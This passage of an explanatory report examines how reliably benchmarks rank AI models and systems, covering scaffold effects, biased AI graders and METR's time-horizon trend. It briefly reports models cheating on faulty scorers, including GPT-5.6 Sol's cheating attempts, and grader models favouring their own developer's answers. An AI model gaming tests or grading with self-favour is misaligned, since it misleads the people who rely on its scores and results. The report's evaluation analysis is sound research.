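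The formula is different for ranking complete systems, each a fixed pair of model and scaffold. Differences between scaffolds, and in how well each model suits its scaffold, count as signal here instead of error. A company that buys the pair as a package does not care whether the model or the scaffold is responsible for its performance.

### Reliable for systems, less so for models

The results for the nine benchmarks differ greatly between these two uses.

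| Benchmark | What agents do | Tasks | Reliability for ranking systems | Reliability for ranking models | The same with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | reproduce results of scientific papers | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | write scientific code | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | analyse scientific data | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| TAU-bench (airline) | serve airline customers | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
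| SWE-bench Verified Mini | repair software | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | solve programming contest problems | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | answer questions using several tools | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | search the web for everyday information | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | operate live websites | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

All nine benchmarks rank systems reliably, but only two rank the underlying models with a reliability above 0.7. Adding tasks would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would raise that reliability by at most 0.097 (on the airline part of TAU-bench). The three benchmarks with the most tasks are among the four least reliable for ranking models, while the most reliable, CORE-Bench Hard, has only 45 tasks.

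Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similar the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would be under two different scaffolds. On a scale from 0 to 1, this inter-scaffold reliability was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web. If one model ranks above another on Online-Mind2Web, the order may mainly reflect how well each model works with that particular scaffold. A scaffold can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its total score.

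These figures are uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for the 0.151 figure runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Some benchmarks provide even less information. USACO has 13 models but only 14 pairs of model and scaffold, so just one model ran with both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two models did. The low values for these two benchmarks partly reflect the assumptions of the statistical model. It is safer to conclude that these benchmarks have not established a ranking of models than that scaffolds reorder the models.

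Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If all the models are about equally good, V_M is small and reliability is low, however well the benchmark is designed. The same 50 tasks could rank models from 2023 to 2026 almost perfectly but fail to rank the five best models from a single month.

Another recent analysis, *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026), found much less interaction between models and scaffolds. It fitted a statistical model to results from four programming benchmarks. This statistical model gives each AI model and each scaffold its own ability value and adds the two. If that were exactly right, V_MS would be zero and every scaffold would rank the AI models in the same order. The analysis tested this by predicting results for pairs of model and scaffold that were left out of the fit, although the fit included each model and each scaffold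 in other pairs. Accuracy was measured as the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, where guessing gives 0.5. The predictions scored 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A statistical model fitted to all the results scored only 0.949 and 0.935.

Both findings can be true. Most of the success in Ge and colleagues' test comes from knowing which tasks are hard, and a predictor that used only task difficulty already scored 0.852 and 0.839. Two nearly equal models could swap places when the scaffold changes, and the score would barely change. Their data also cover only programming, while the lowest inter-scaffold reliability in the other study is for operating websites. Ge and colleagues warn that their simple addition may stop working as developers train more models together with specialised scaffolds. Until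 someone tests many models with many scaffolds on the same tasks, a large lead under one scaffold probably reflects the model, at least in programming, but a small lead may not.

### Why rankings beat scores, and what reliability leaves out

The theory also implies that a score can never be more reliable than the corresponding ranking. When the score itself matters, for example because a rule applies to every model above 50%, the difficulty of the chosen tasks and the general quality of the scaffold also count as errors and add to the denominator. In Hardy and colleagues' data, scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks. On several, adding tasks made the ranking more reliable but left the score's reliability near zero. Hardy and colleagues regard this part of the analysis as illustrative, but they conclude that none of the nine benchmarks supports reliable claims about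 a model's absolute score.

This applies to scores as measures of ability on similar tasks with similar scaffolds. A system's score on the benchmark's fixed tasks can still be accurate.

Reliability measures only whether the same ranking would appear again, so a highly reliable ranking can still be wrong. An agent that often gives up would gain from TAU-bench's faulty scorer on any similar set of airline tasks, and that gain would be counted as ability in the reliability calculation. The same applies to a model that cheats whenever it can. Tasks and scorers therefore still need to be audited, even when reliability is high.

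### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

Drawing tasks from several benchmarks is a better way to find the best general agent than adding more tasks to one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues project that a ranking of models across varied tasks has a reliability of about 0.44 if all the tasks come from one benchmark, and 0.75 if the same number of tasks comes from nine benchmarks.

Both reliability figures follow roughly from the reported variances. If the lasting variance between models is set to 1, the variance from models suiting particular benchmarks is about 0.44, from models suiting particular scaffolds 0.21, and from models suiting particular combinations of benchmark and scaffold 0.50. With one benchmark and one scaffold, these errors add up to 1.15, which gives a reliability of 1/2.15, or 0.47. With nine benchmarks, the two variances that involve benchmarks shrink to a ninth, so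 the errors add up to 0.32 and the reliability is 0.76. The calculation leaves out the number of tasks because, with hundreds of them, the noise from individual tasks is already negligible. Most of the error that remains with nine benchmarks comes from the scaffold, and running every benchmark with a second scaffold as well would raise the reliability to about 0.85.

Spreading tasks this way also saves money. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a projected reliability of 0.71. When the researchers repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, the resulting rankings correlated with the full one at 0.93 on average. But the same model came first in only 83% of the draws, and models moved by an average of four places. A small, varied test can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but it can't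 reliably identify the best one.

The reliability of a combined ranking also depends on how good its benchmarks are. Removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered reliability more than removing any other benchmark, because it separates models especially well. A ranking based on nine noisy benchmarks could be less reliable than one based on three good ones.

The method of averaging also matters. A plain average of published scores depends partly on which scaffolds and benchmarks each model was run on. Hardy and colleagues estimated each model's ability after correcting for these differences, then checked both the plain and corrected rankings against four outside benchmarks. Where an outside benchmark resembled one of the nine in their data, they removed the similar one from the data before comparing. On average, the plain ranking agreed with the outside ranking on about 73% of pairs of models, and the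 corrected ranking on about 89%. The corrected ranking did better on all four benchmarks, but three of them had only six or seven models in common with the data, and none of the four differences is statistically clear by itself. Even the corrected ranking often gives close to even odds on which of two neighbouring models is better.

### Forecasting averages and single tasks

Averages are also easier to forecast than individual task scores. Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, predicted the scores of larger language models from those of smaller ones. When he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in training compute, his forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, were off by about 6 percentage points. His forecasts for individual tasks in the larger BIG-Bench collection were off by about 18 points, though still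 better than chance.

Averages are more predictable because forecasts that are too high for some tasks offset forecasts that are too low for others. If forecasts for the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard were each off by about 18 points and the errors were independent, the average would be off by about 18/√23, or 4 points. The actual error of 6 points suggests that the tasks share some of the error. Averaging cannot remove shared error. For example, if a new training method improved scores on every task at once, it would push all the forecasts toward being too low.

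Results from BIG-Bench also show that a forecast's accuracy depends on what data the forecaster already has. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, trained predictors on 56,143 results from six families of models. When they hid randomly chosen results, their best predictors explained more than 95% of the variation in the hidden ones. This was fairly easy because the predictor had often seen the same model on the same task with slightly more or fewer worked examples in the prompt. When they hid whole families of models on whole tasks, the figure fell to 86%. Larger models were harder to predict than smaller ones, which is a problem for forecasting the next and largest model.

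Later work cast more doubt on forecasting single-task performance from scale. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data and found that performance followed a simple trend closely in only 39% of cases. In the others it stayed flat, jumped, got worse or was too noisy to show a trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could turn one pattern into another. A smooth curve for one task, measured one way, is therefore weak evidence of how performance on that task will change with further scaling.

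By 2026 researchers could predict new results from little testing, as long as they predicted averages. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions in 163 sets. For a new model, their method picks a few informative questions and uses the answers to predict its score on sets of questions the model has not yet tried. After only 16 questions, the predictions for 112 such sets were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. After 128 questions the error was still between 5 and 6 points, so eight times as many questions reduced it by less than 2 points.

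Part of the remaining error is noise in the measured scores used to check the predictions. The researchers set aside 128 questions from each set for this check, and a score near 50% on that many questions has a standard error of 4.4 points. The method works because models that do well on one set tend to do well on others. The main results exclude models that reason at length before answering, although a preliminary analysis suggests that the results also hold for those models. The method predicts a model's score on a whole set of questions, but not which questions the model will get wrong.

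Ge and colleagues worked on that harder problem for programming agents. For tasks that no agent had tried, they estimated the difficulty from the task description, the existing code, the tests and the reference solution, and combined it with the known ability of each agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a predictor that used only each agent's average success rate scored 0.718 on their measure, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding the estimated difficulty raised this to 0.841, but on the three other benchmarks the best results were only between 0.76 and 0.80. When the tasks came from a benchmark not used in the fit, the best scores were 0.696 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 for GSO, a benchmark about making programs faster. Ge and colleagues describe such predictions as a coarse first estimate. One can predict fairly well whether an agent will succeed on a task when there are already results for both, but for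 a new kind of task one can tell little more than that some tasks are probably harder than others.

### When the grader changes the order

Rankings are robust to errors that affect every system equally, such as a grader being too generous or too strict with all of them. But a language model that grades answers can easily make errors that differ between systems, and these can change the order.

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well automated graders rank models without an answer key. Its own 500 questions, taken from the Stack Exchange websites, are unsolved, so the researchers tested the graders on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many disciplines, and hid the correct answers from them. Six graders, ranging from a weak model with a simple prompt to a procedure with several rounds of checks, ranked five models. Four of the five models came first under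 at least one grader. The rankings did not become steadily more accurate as the graders improved, although the strongest grader's ranking matched the true order.

AI graders often favour answers from models made by the same company. Google's Gemini greatly overrated its own answers, and OpenAI's models overrated answers from other OpenAI models. Claude overrated all models' answers, which distorts a ranking less. The grading procedure based on OpenAI's o3, which uses several rounds of checks, removed most of the favouritism.

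A grader's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it ranks models correctly. The published figures imply that only 13% of the answers in the main comparison of graders were correct, so a grader that rejected every answer would have been right 87% of the time. That is higher than the most accurate grader in the study (85.4%), but such a grader could not rank the models at all. Only 40% of the answers that the most precise grader approved were correct. On unsolved questions, nobody can check which grader has the order right, so Nie and colleagues advise against building leaderboards on such graders alone. They ask human experts to verify the answers that pass.

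Newer graders have some of the same problems. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 models as graders, including several released in early 2026, on about 541,000 judgements. The ranking of the graders themselves also changed with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th of 21 on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences between answers, and 20th on JudgeBench, which uses objectively correct answers. On MT-Bench, graders next to each other in the ranking differed by less than one point on average, so a tiny change could move a grader several places.

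Repeating a test does not necessarily reveal position bias. Two graders, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each gave almost the same verdicts every time but clearly favored answers in one position. Qwen chose the same position about 69% of the time, although each pair of answers appeared in both orders. If an evaluator always showed model A's answers in that position, A would win reliably but undeservedly. Showing every pair in both orders gives both models the same advantage, so the bias affects their scores equally instead of favoring one model.

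Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no preference for answers in a particular position, and all 21 graders had very little preference for longer answers, a well-known weakness of earlier graders. But graders can be biased in ways that nobody has measured yet. One check is to repeat the ranking with graders from different developers and compare a sample of their verdicts with those of human experts. If several graders that largely agree with the experts rank the same model first, favouritism is an unlikely explanation for its lead. If those graders disagree about which model is first, the evaluation has not established a leader.

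### When the order does not carry over

The ImageNet models kept their order on new photographs of the same kind, but they might not keep it on a different kind of task. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) show in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* how much the order can change. They ran 23 openly available models on four commonsense benchmarks, which test everyday knowledge by asking, for example, how a story is likely to continue or which of two objects would serve a purpose. They also ran the models on repaired versions of the same four benchmarks and on eight other tasks that need unstated everyday knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request.

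Three of the four repaired benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals did. The exception was WinoWhat, which rephrases sentences from the WinoGrande benchmark. None of the repairs made the rankings systematically better at predicting performance on the eight other tasks. The known faults had mostly affected the models in similar ways, so removing them did not make the benchmarks more useful for choosing a model.

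The commonsense rankings carried over well to only two of the eight tasks, predicting what a character with a mistaken belief will think and judging whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. On a task about what speakers imply, some correlations were negative. On average, models moved six places between a commonsense benchmark and another task. Shuffling 23 models at random would move them 7.7 places on average, so for many of these tasks the commonsense ranking was not much better than a random one. Typically, about one of the top three models on a commonsense benchmark was also in the top three on another task.

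Noise probably explains part of this. One of the eight tasks had only 31 examples and another had 60. The models, which had 1 to 72 billion parameters, were mostly small or old, and stronger models might show a clearer pattern. But noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the benchmarks predicted tasks in their own supposed area no better than tasks in other areas. For example, a high rank on a test of social common sense was no better evidence of success at the social tasks than at the others. After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for the models' size, family and scores on unrelated tests, none of the correlations was statistically significant.

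A ranking can stay much the same on new questions, and even after old ones are corrected, and still be a poor guide to a different task that sounds similar. Using it for that task requires separate evidence that the order carries over. Running a handful of candidates on a few dozen examples of the real task is often the easiest way to get that evidence.

### What an average hides

Averages are stable because strengths and weaknesses cancel out, which is also why they can mislead. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, ten for each of ten skills. Model A solves eight tasks in every skill. Model B solves nine tasks in each of eight skills, eight in the ninth and none in the tenth. Both score 80%, and both would probably score close to 80% on a new set of 100 tasks of the same kind. If the tenth skill is reading drug doses from a prescription, a hospital that compares only the averages would have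 no reason to prefer Model A.

Composite scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, hide even more about a model's individual skills, because they cover more of them. Methods that predict performance from a few questions have the same weakness. They rely on a new model having roughly the same pattern of strengths as earlier models, so they are least accurate when a model has an unusual gap, which is what a cautious buyer most wants to know about.

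Scores for each skill help, but they are much less precise. With 100 tasks, a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. With ten tasks, it is almost 13 points. Model B's complete failure would still be detectable, since a model that solves none of ten tasks is unlikely to have a true success rate above about 30%. But a difference between 80% and 60% on one skill could easily be noise. Ten tasks for each of ten skills are therefore enough to rule out a severe weakness in each skill, but not to determine which of two decent models is better at any one of them. Anyone whose decision depends on a single skill needs more tasks for that skill and can do without most of the tasks for other skills.

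## Is the trend in task length firmer than any one model's figure?

A time horizon is also a kind of average, because it condenses a model's results on many tasks into one number. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express what models can do in terms of human work. The main figure is the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. When METR plots the horizons of the best models since 2019 against their release dates, on a chart where every doubling has the same height, the points lie close to a straight line. This means the horizon has been doubling at fairly regular intervals.

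The trend in task length is firmer than the estimate for any one model. Reasonable changes to the analysis can nearly halve one model's estimated time horizon while hardly affecting the doubling time since 2019. The doubling time over the last year or two is less certain, because some errors affect the newest models most.

### From human times to a time horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the task set METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A program scores every answer.

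METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. It typically collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very long times less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR has no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

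Each model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

- p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task.
- t is the human time for that task.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

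When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, and gives each task in a large family less weight so that near-duplicates do not dominate. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, roughly the values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the curve gives a success rate of 82% on one-hour tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. The same curve gives the 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is about 70 minutes in this example.

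The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model works on its own. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. Even among tasks about as long as a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

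A model tends to get the same result each time it attempts a given task, so extra attempts add little information. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that all of a model's attempts at a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Precision therefore depends mainly on the number of different tasks, and few of them are long.

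METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### How loose one figure is

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes to locate the point where success falls to 50%, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. No task was longer than 30 hours, so METR had little evidence of the task length at which the model would stop succeeding.

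METR calculated the interval with a bootstrap that resamples task families, tasks and attempts. It covers the luck of which tasks are in the set, but not the choices that the analysts made. In March 2026 Barry tested those choices in a research note for METR, with these results for Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 hours |
| Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
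| Other reasonable curves | as low as about 8 hours |
| Correcting for noise in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Using only the private tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Using only the private tasks and correcting for noise | 5.3 hours |

Oddly, crediting the model with more successes would lower its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. This is because the logistic curve makes success on very short tasks almost certain, so a few careless failures there fit it very badly. The best fit is then a shallower curve, which allows for those failures but crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls and the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours. Several of the other curves that Barry tried allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, and most of these also give a shorter 50% horizon.

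Descriptions and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks. Leaving these tasks out lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, but changed the horizon of most other models by only 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop for Opus 4.6 comes from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor on four of them, and it is generally strong at this kind of optimisation problem. Simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised the answers, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Even without memorisation, a handful of tasks can evidently move the figure for a model near the limit of the test by several hours.

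The correction for noise is the most uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Errors this large make most of the longest recorded times too long. Among many tasks that really take eight hours, some will be recorded as taking four hours and others 16, and those recorded at 16 will be among the longest in the set. These overestimates inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

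To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added more random noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times with no noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7.6 hours. But adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon, so the right correction for a leading model could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. A simpler check, capping every human time at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

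METR also found a mistake in its analysis. Its fit penalized steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Correcting this in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

All the figures in the table fall inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours. Barry concludes that the choice of tasks still adds more uncertainty than the choice of analysis. We can be fairly confident that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of at least about five hours on tasks like these, but not that its horizon was nearer 12 hours than eight. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

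Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than any one model's figure. But Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### Why the slope is steadier

Suppose every human time in METR's data is twice what it should be. In the formula, log h − log t stays the same if both h and t double, so the fit gives the same success rates and double the horizon for every model. On METR's chart, every point moves up by one doubling, so the line is higher but its slope is the same.

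More generally, if the horizon doubles every D months, then

log₂ h = a + m/D

where m is the number of months since the start and a is the starting level. Multiplying every horizon by a constant c adds log₂ c to a and does not change D. An error like this is shared between all the models.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor c does change the date at which models reach a given horizon, by D × log₂ c months, where D is the doubling time in months. If every horizon were ten times too long and the doubling time were seven months, models would reach a one-month horizon 23 months later than the date read off the trend line. A tenfold error therefore matters much less for a rough forecast of when models will be able to do month-long tasks than for a claim about what a model can do today.

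The slope changes when the error depends on task length. Suppose the human completion times are right for short tasks but twice as long as they should be for the longest ones. Only the newest models succeed at many long tasks, so only their horizons are inflated. If METR measures n doublings over T months and the last horizon is too long by a factor of c, the true doubling time is T/(n − log₂ c) months rather than T/n.

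| Period | Measured doublings | Measured doubling time | True doubling time if the last horizon is twice too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 months | 12 | 7 months | 7.6 months |
| 16 months | 4 | 4 months | 5.3 months |

The mistake removes one doubling in both cases. Over seven years that is one in 12, and the doubling time rises by 9%. Over 16 months it is one in four, and the doubling time rises by a third. (This simplified calculation uses only the first and last models. A line fitted through all of them would change less if only the last model were inflated, and somewhat more if the whole second half were.)

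The example is realistic, because METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and relies on estimates for the rest. Kwa argues that this hardly matters for the long-run trend, since the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. But he also reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that METR could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025 if it has systematically misjudged the long tasks. The table shows why both can be right.

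Most of Barry's corrections shorten the horizons of recent models and leave earlier ones nearly unchanged. The noise correction cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, or about 0.64 doublings. Applying the same cut to the last model in each row of the table would raise the doubling time from 7 to 7.4 months over the long period and from 4 to 4.8 months over the short one.

Cheating could distort the trend more. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the cheating attempts instead of counting them as failures adds 2.7 doublings to the estimated task length, more than half the progress in a window of four doublings. A recent trend that ends with such a model mostly reflects how the analyst treats cheating.

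The choice of success rate affects a model's horizon much more than the slope of the trend. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, but METR finds very similar trends at both success rates. The two trends are not fully independent, because both horizons come from a curve with only two adjustable numbers. This can even make a model that improves on long tasks appear to have a shorter 80% horizon. A 99% horizon cannot be measured for now. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

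### Recalculating with uncertain human times

ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this reasoning on METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November. METR treats the human time for each task as if it were known exactly. ErnestScribbler instead carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation to see how much the horizons and the doubling time would change.

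The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people, for instance because everyone METR timed was unusually fast or unusually slow. That is about 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of seven months, the date of any milestone would move by about eight months.

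Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If someone gives up on a task after five hours, the task probably takes longer than that, and METR loses this information by averaging only the successful times. Kwa left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Including them lengthens the horizons, while most of Barry's corrections shorten them, so the published figures aren't necessarily too high. The slope changes little, because even if the oldest model gained 28% and the newest 47%, the ratio between them would change by a factor of 1.15, or a fifth of a doubling.

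ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the doubling time. If METR did, those people would have finished the tasks faster than the others would have, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are and METR would underestimate how fast the horizon grows. If the people who did the longest tasks were 1.5 times as fast as the others, the true doubling time would be 6.7 months instead of 7 over the long period, and 3.5 instead of 4 over the short one.

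This bias is plausible because skill did vary with the kind of task. METR reports that the people who attempted its software tasks had more experience than those who attempted the machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It is unclear whether skill also rose with task length, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would show this. The bias would make progress look slower than it is, while overestimating the length of the longest tasks would make it look faster. The two errors could partly cancel, but nobody knows how large either one is.

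### What happened when METR changed the tasks

METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1, early in 2026, provided a different kind of test. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a scorer was easy to cheat. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

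| Period | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The perfect agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and did not run any model from before 2023 on the new tasks. Those estimates strongly affect the slope of such a long trend line. The other two rows are a better test, and in them the doubling time fell by about a fifth.

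The doubling time fell because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold (5.7 doublings) on the old tasks and 91-fold (6.5 doublings) on the new ones. None of these changes is surprising for a single model, given how wide the intervals are, but together they made the trend steeper.

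METR changed its testing software at the same time, but this explains little of the difference. Three models attempted the new tasks with both the old and the new software, and each model's horizon differed by at most three minutes between the two. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no strict rule for selecting them. Two careful teams could therefore build reasonable sets of tasks and still measure somewhat different recent trends.

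The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which is proportionally much narrower than the interval for Opus 4.5's horizon, under 3 hours to over 12. But small differences in doubling time compound. The horizon grows about fivefold in a year if it doubles every 161 days, and more than tenfold if it doubles every 107.

In November 2026 METR extended the measurements again, in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which lies between the Time Horizon 1.1 figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable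 Tasks* (2026). (Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement.)

Adding longer tasks addresses one of the main weaknesses of the earlier figures, which was that the best models could already do nearly all the tasks. But it also makes the trend more reliant on estimated task lengths. Few people will spend weeks on a task just to be timed, so the lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be estimates, and the recent slope depends on those tasks.

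### From a slope to a forecast

Even when the slope is well measured, a forecast depends on which period's slope is extrapolated. The best model at the end of 2025 had a horizon of about five hours. A year later, the best horizon would be about 16 hours if the doubling time were seven months, or about 50 hours if it were 3.6 months.

A METR researcher who had to make this choice early in 2026 started from the long-run trend, which implied a task length of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The researcher raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, but soon judged even that too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

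Forecasts also depend on which curve is fitted to the data. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four reasonable statistical models of how the horizon grows over time. They fit the Time Horizon 1.1 data about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly. Kwa gives the example of a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, which depends on how much easier or harder each doubling becomes. There is little data about this, and changing this one assumption can move the predicted arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050. The robustness of the measured doubling time is therefore a stronger reason to trust it as a description of past progress than to trust a forecast several years ahead.

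### Equal multiples are not equal steps

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold. The two would be equally large advances if each doubling of human time made a task harder for models by the same amount, which METR assumes in its formula.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve fitted to the models' results. The curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For a model, a task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult on average than one that takes 3 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute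 horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The flexible curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The new horizon estimates differ a lot from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Large differences are expected where the curve is flat, because a small error in a model's estimated ability becomes a large error in its horizon there.

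Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also plotted the ability their statistical model assigns to each AI model, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these values nearly match the points on METR's original chart, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. The two suggest that METR's straight-line formula may measure ability more than task length.

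On this ability scale, equal steps multiply a model's odds of success on any given task by the same amount. The near-straight line on METR's chart can therefore be read as those odds growing by a steady factor, regardless of how well human time predicts difficulty. The finding weakens statements in units of time, such as "models went from 4-minute tasks to 15-minute tasks". It also affects recent doubling times, because a trend that starts with the first GPT-4, from March 2023, begins in the flat region, at a horizon of about four minutes. If GPT-4's true horizon were half or double METR's figure, the number of doublings since then would change by one.

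### Unrealistic tasks and unusual people

Witkin makes two main objections to the whole exercise in *Against the METR graph*. The first is that the tasks are too unlike real work. METR's original paper lists five systematic differences, including that a program has to be able to score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended problems or value judgements. The tasks also involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes have severe consequences in very few. The second objection is that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. Witkin concludes that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

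In its published answers to such objections, METR concedes much of the point about levels. It makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both people and models, and it describes them as much cleaner than most paid work. It found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic scorer is used. It therefore says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate a working day.

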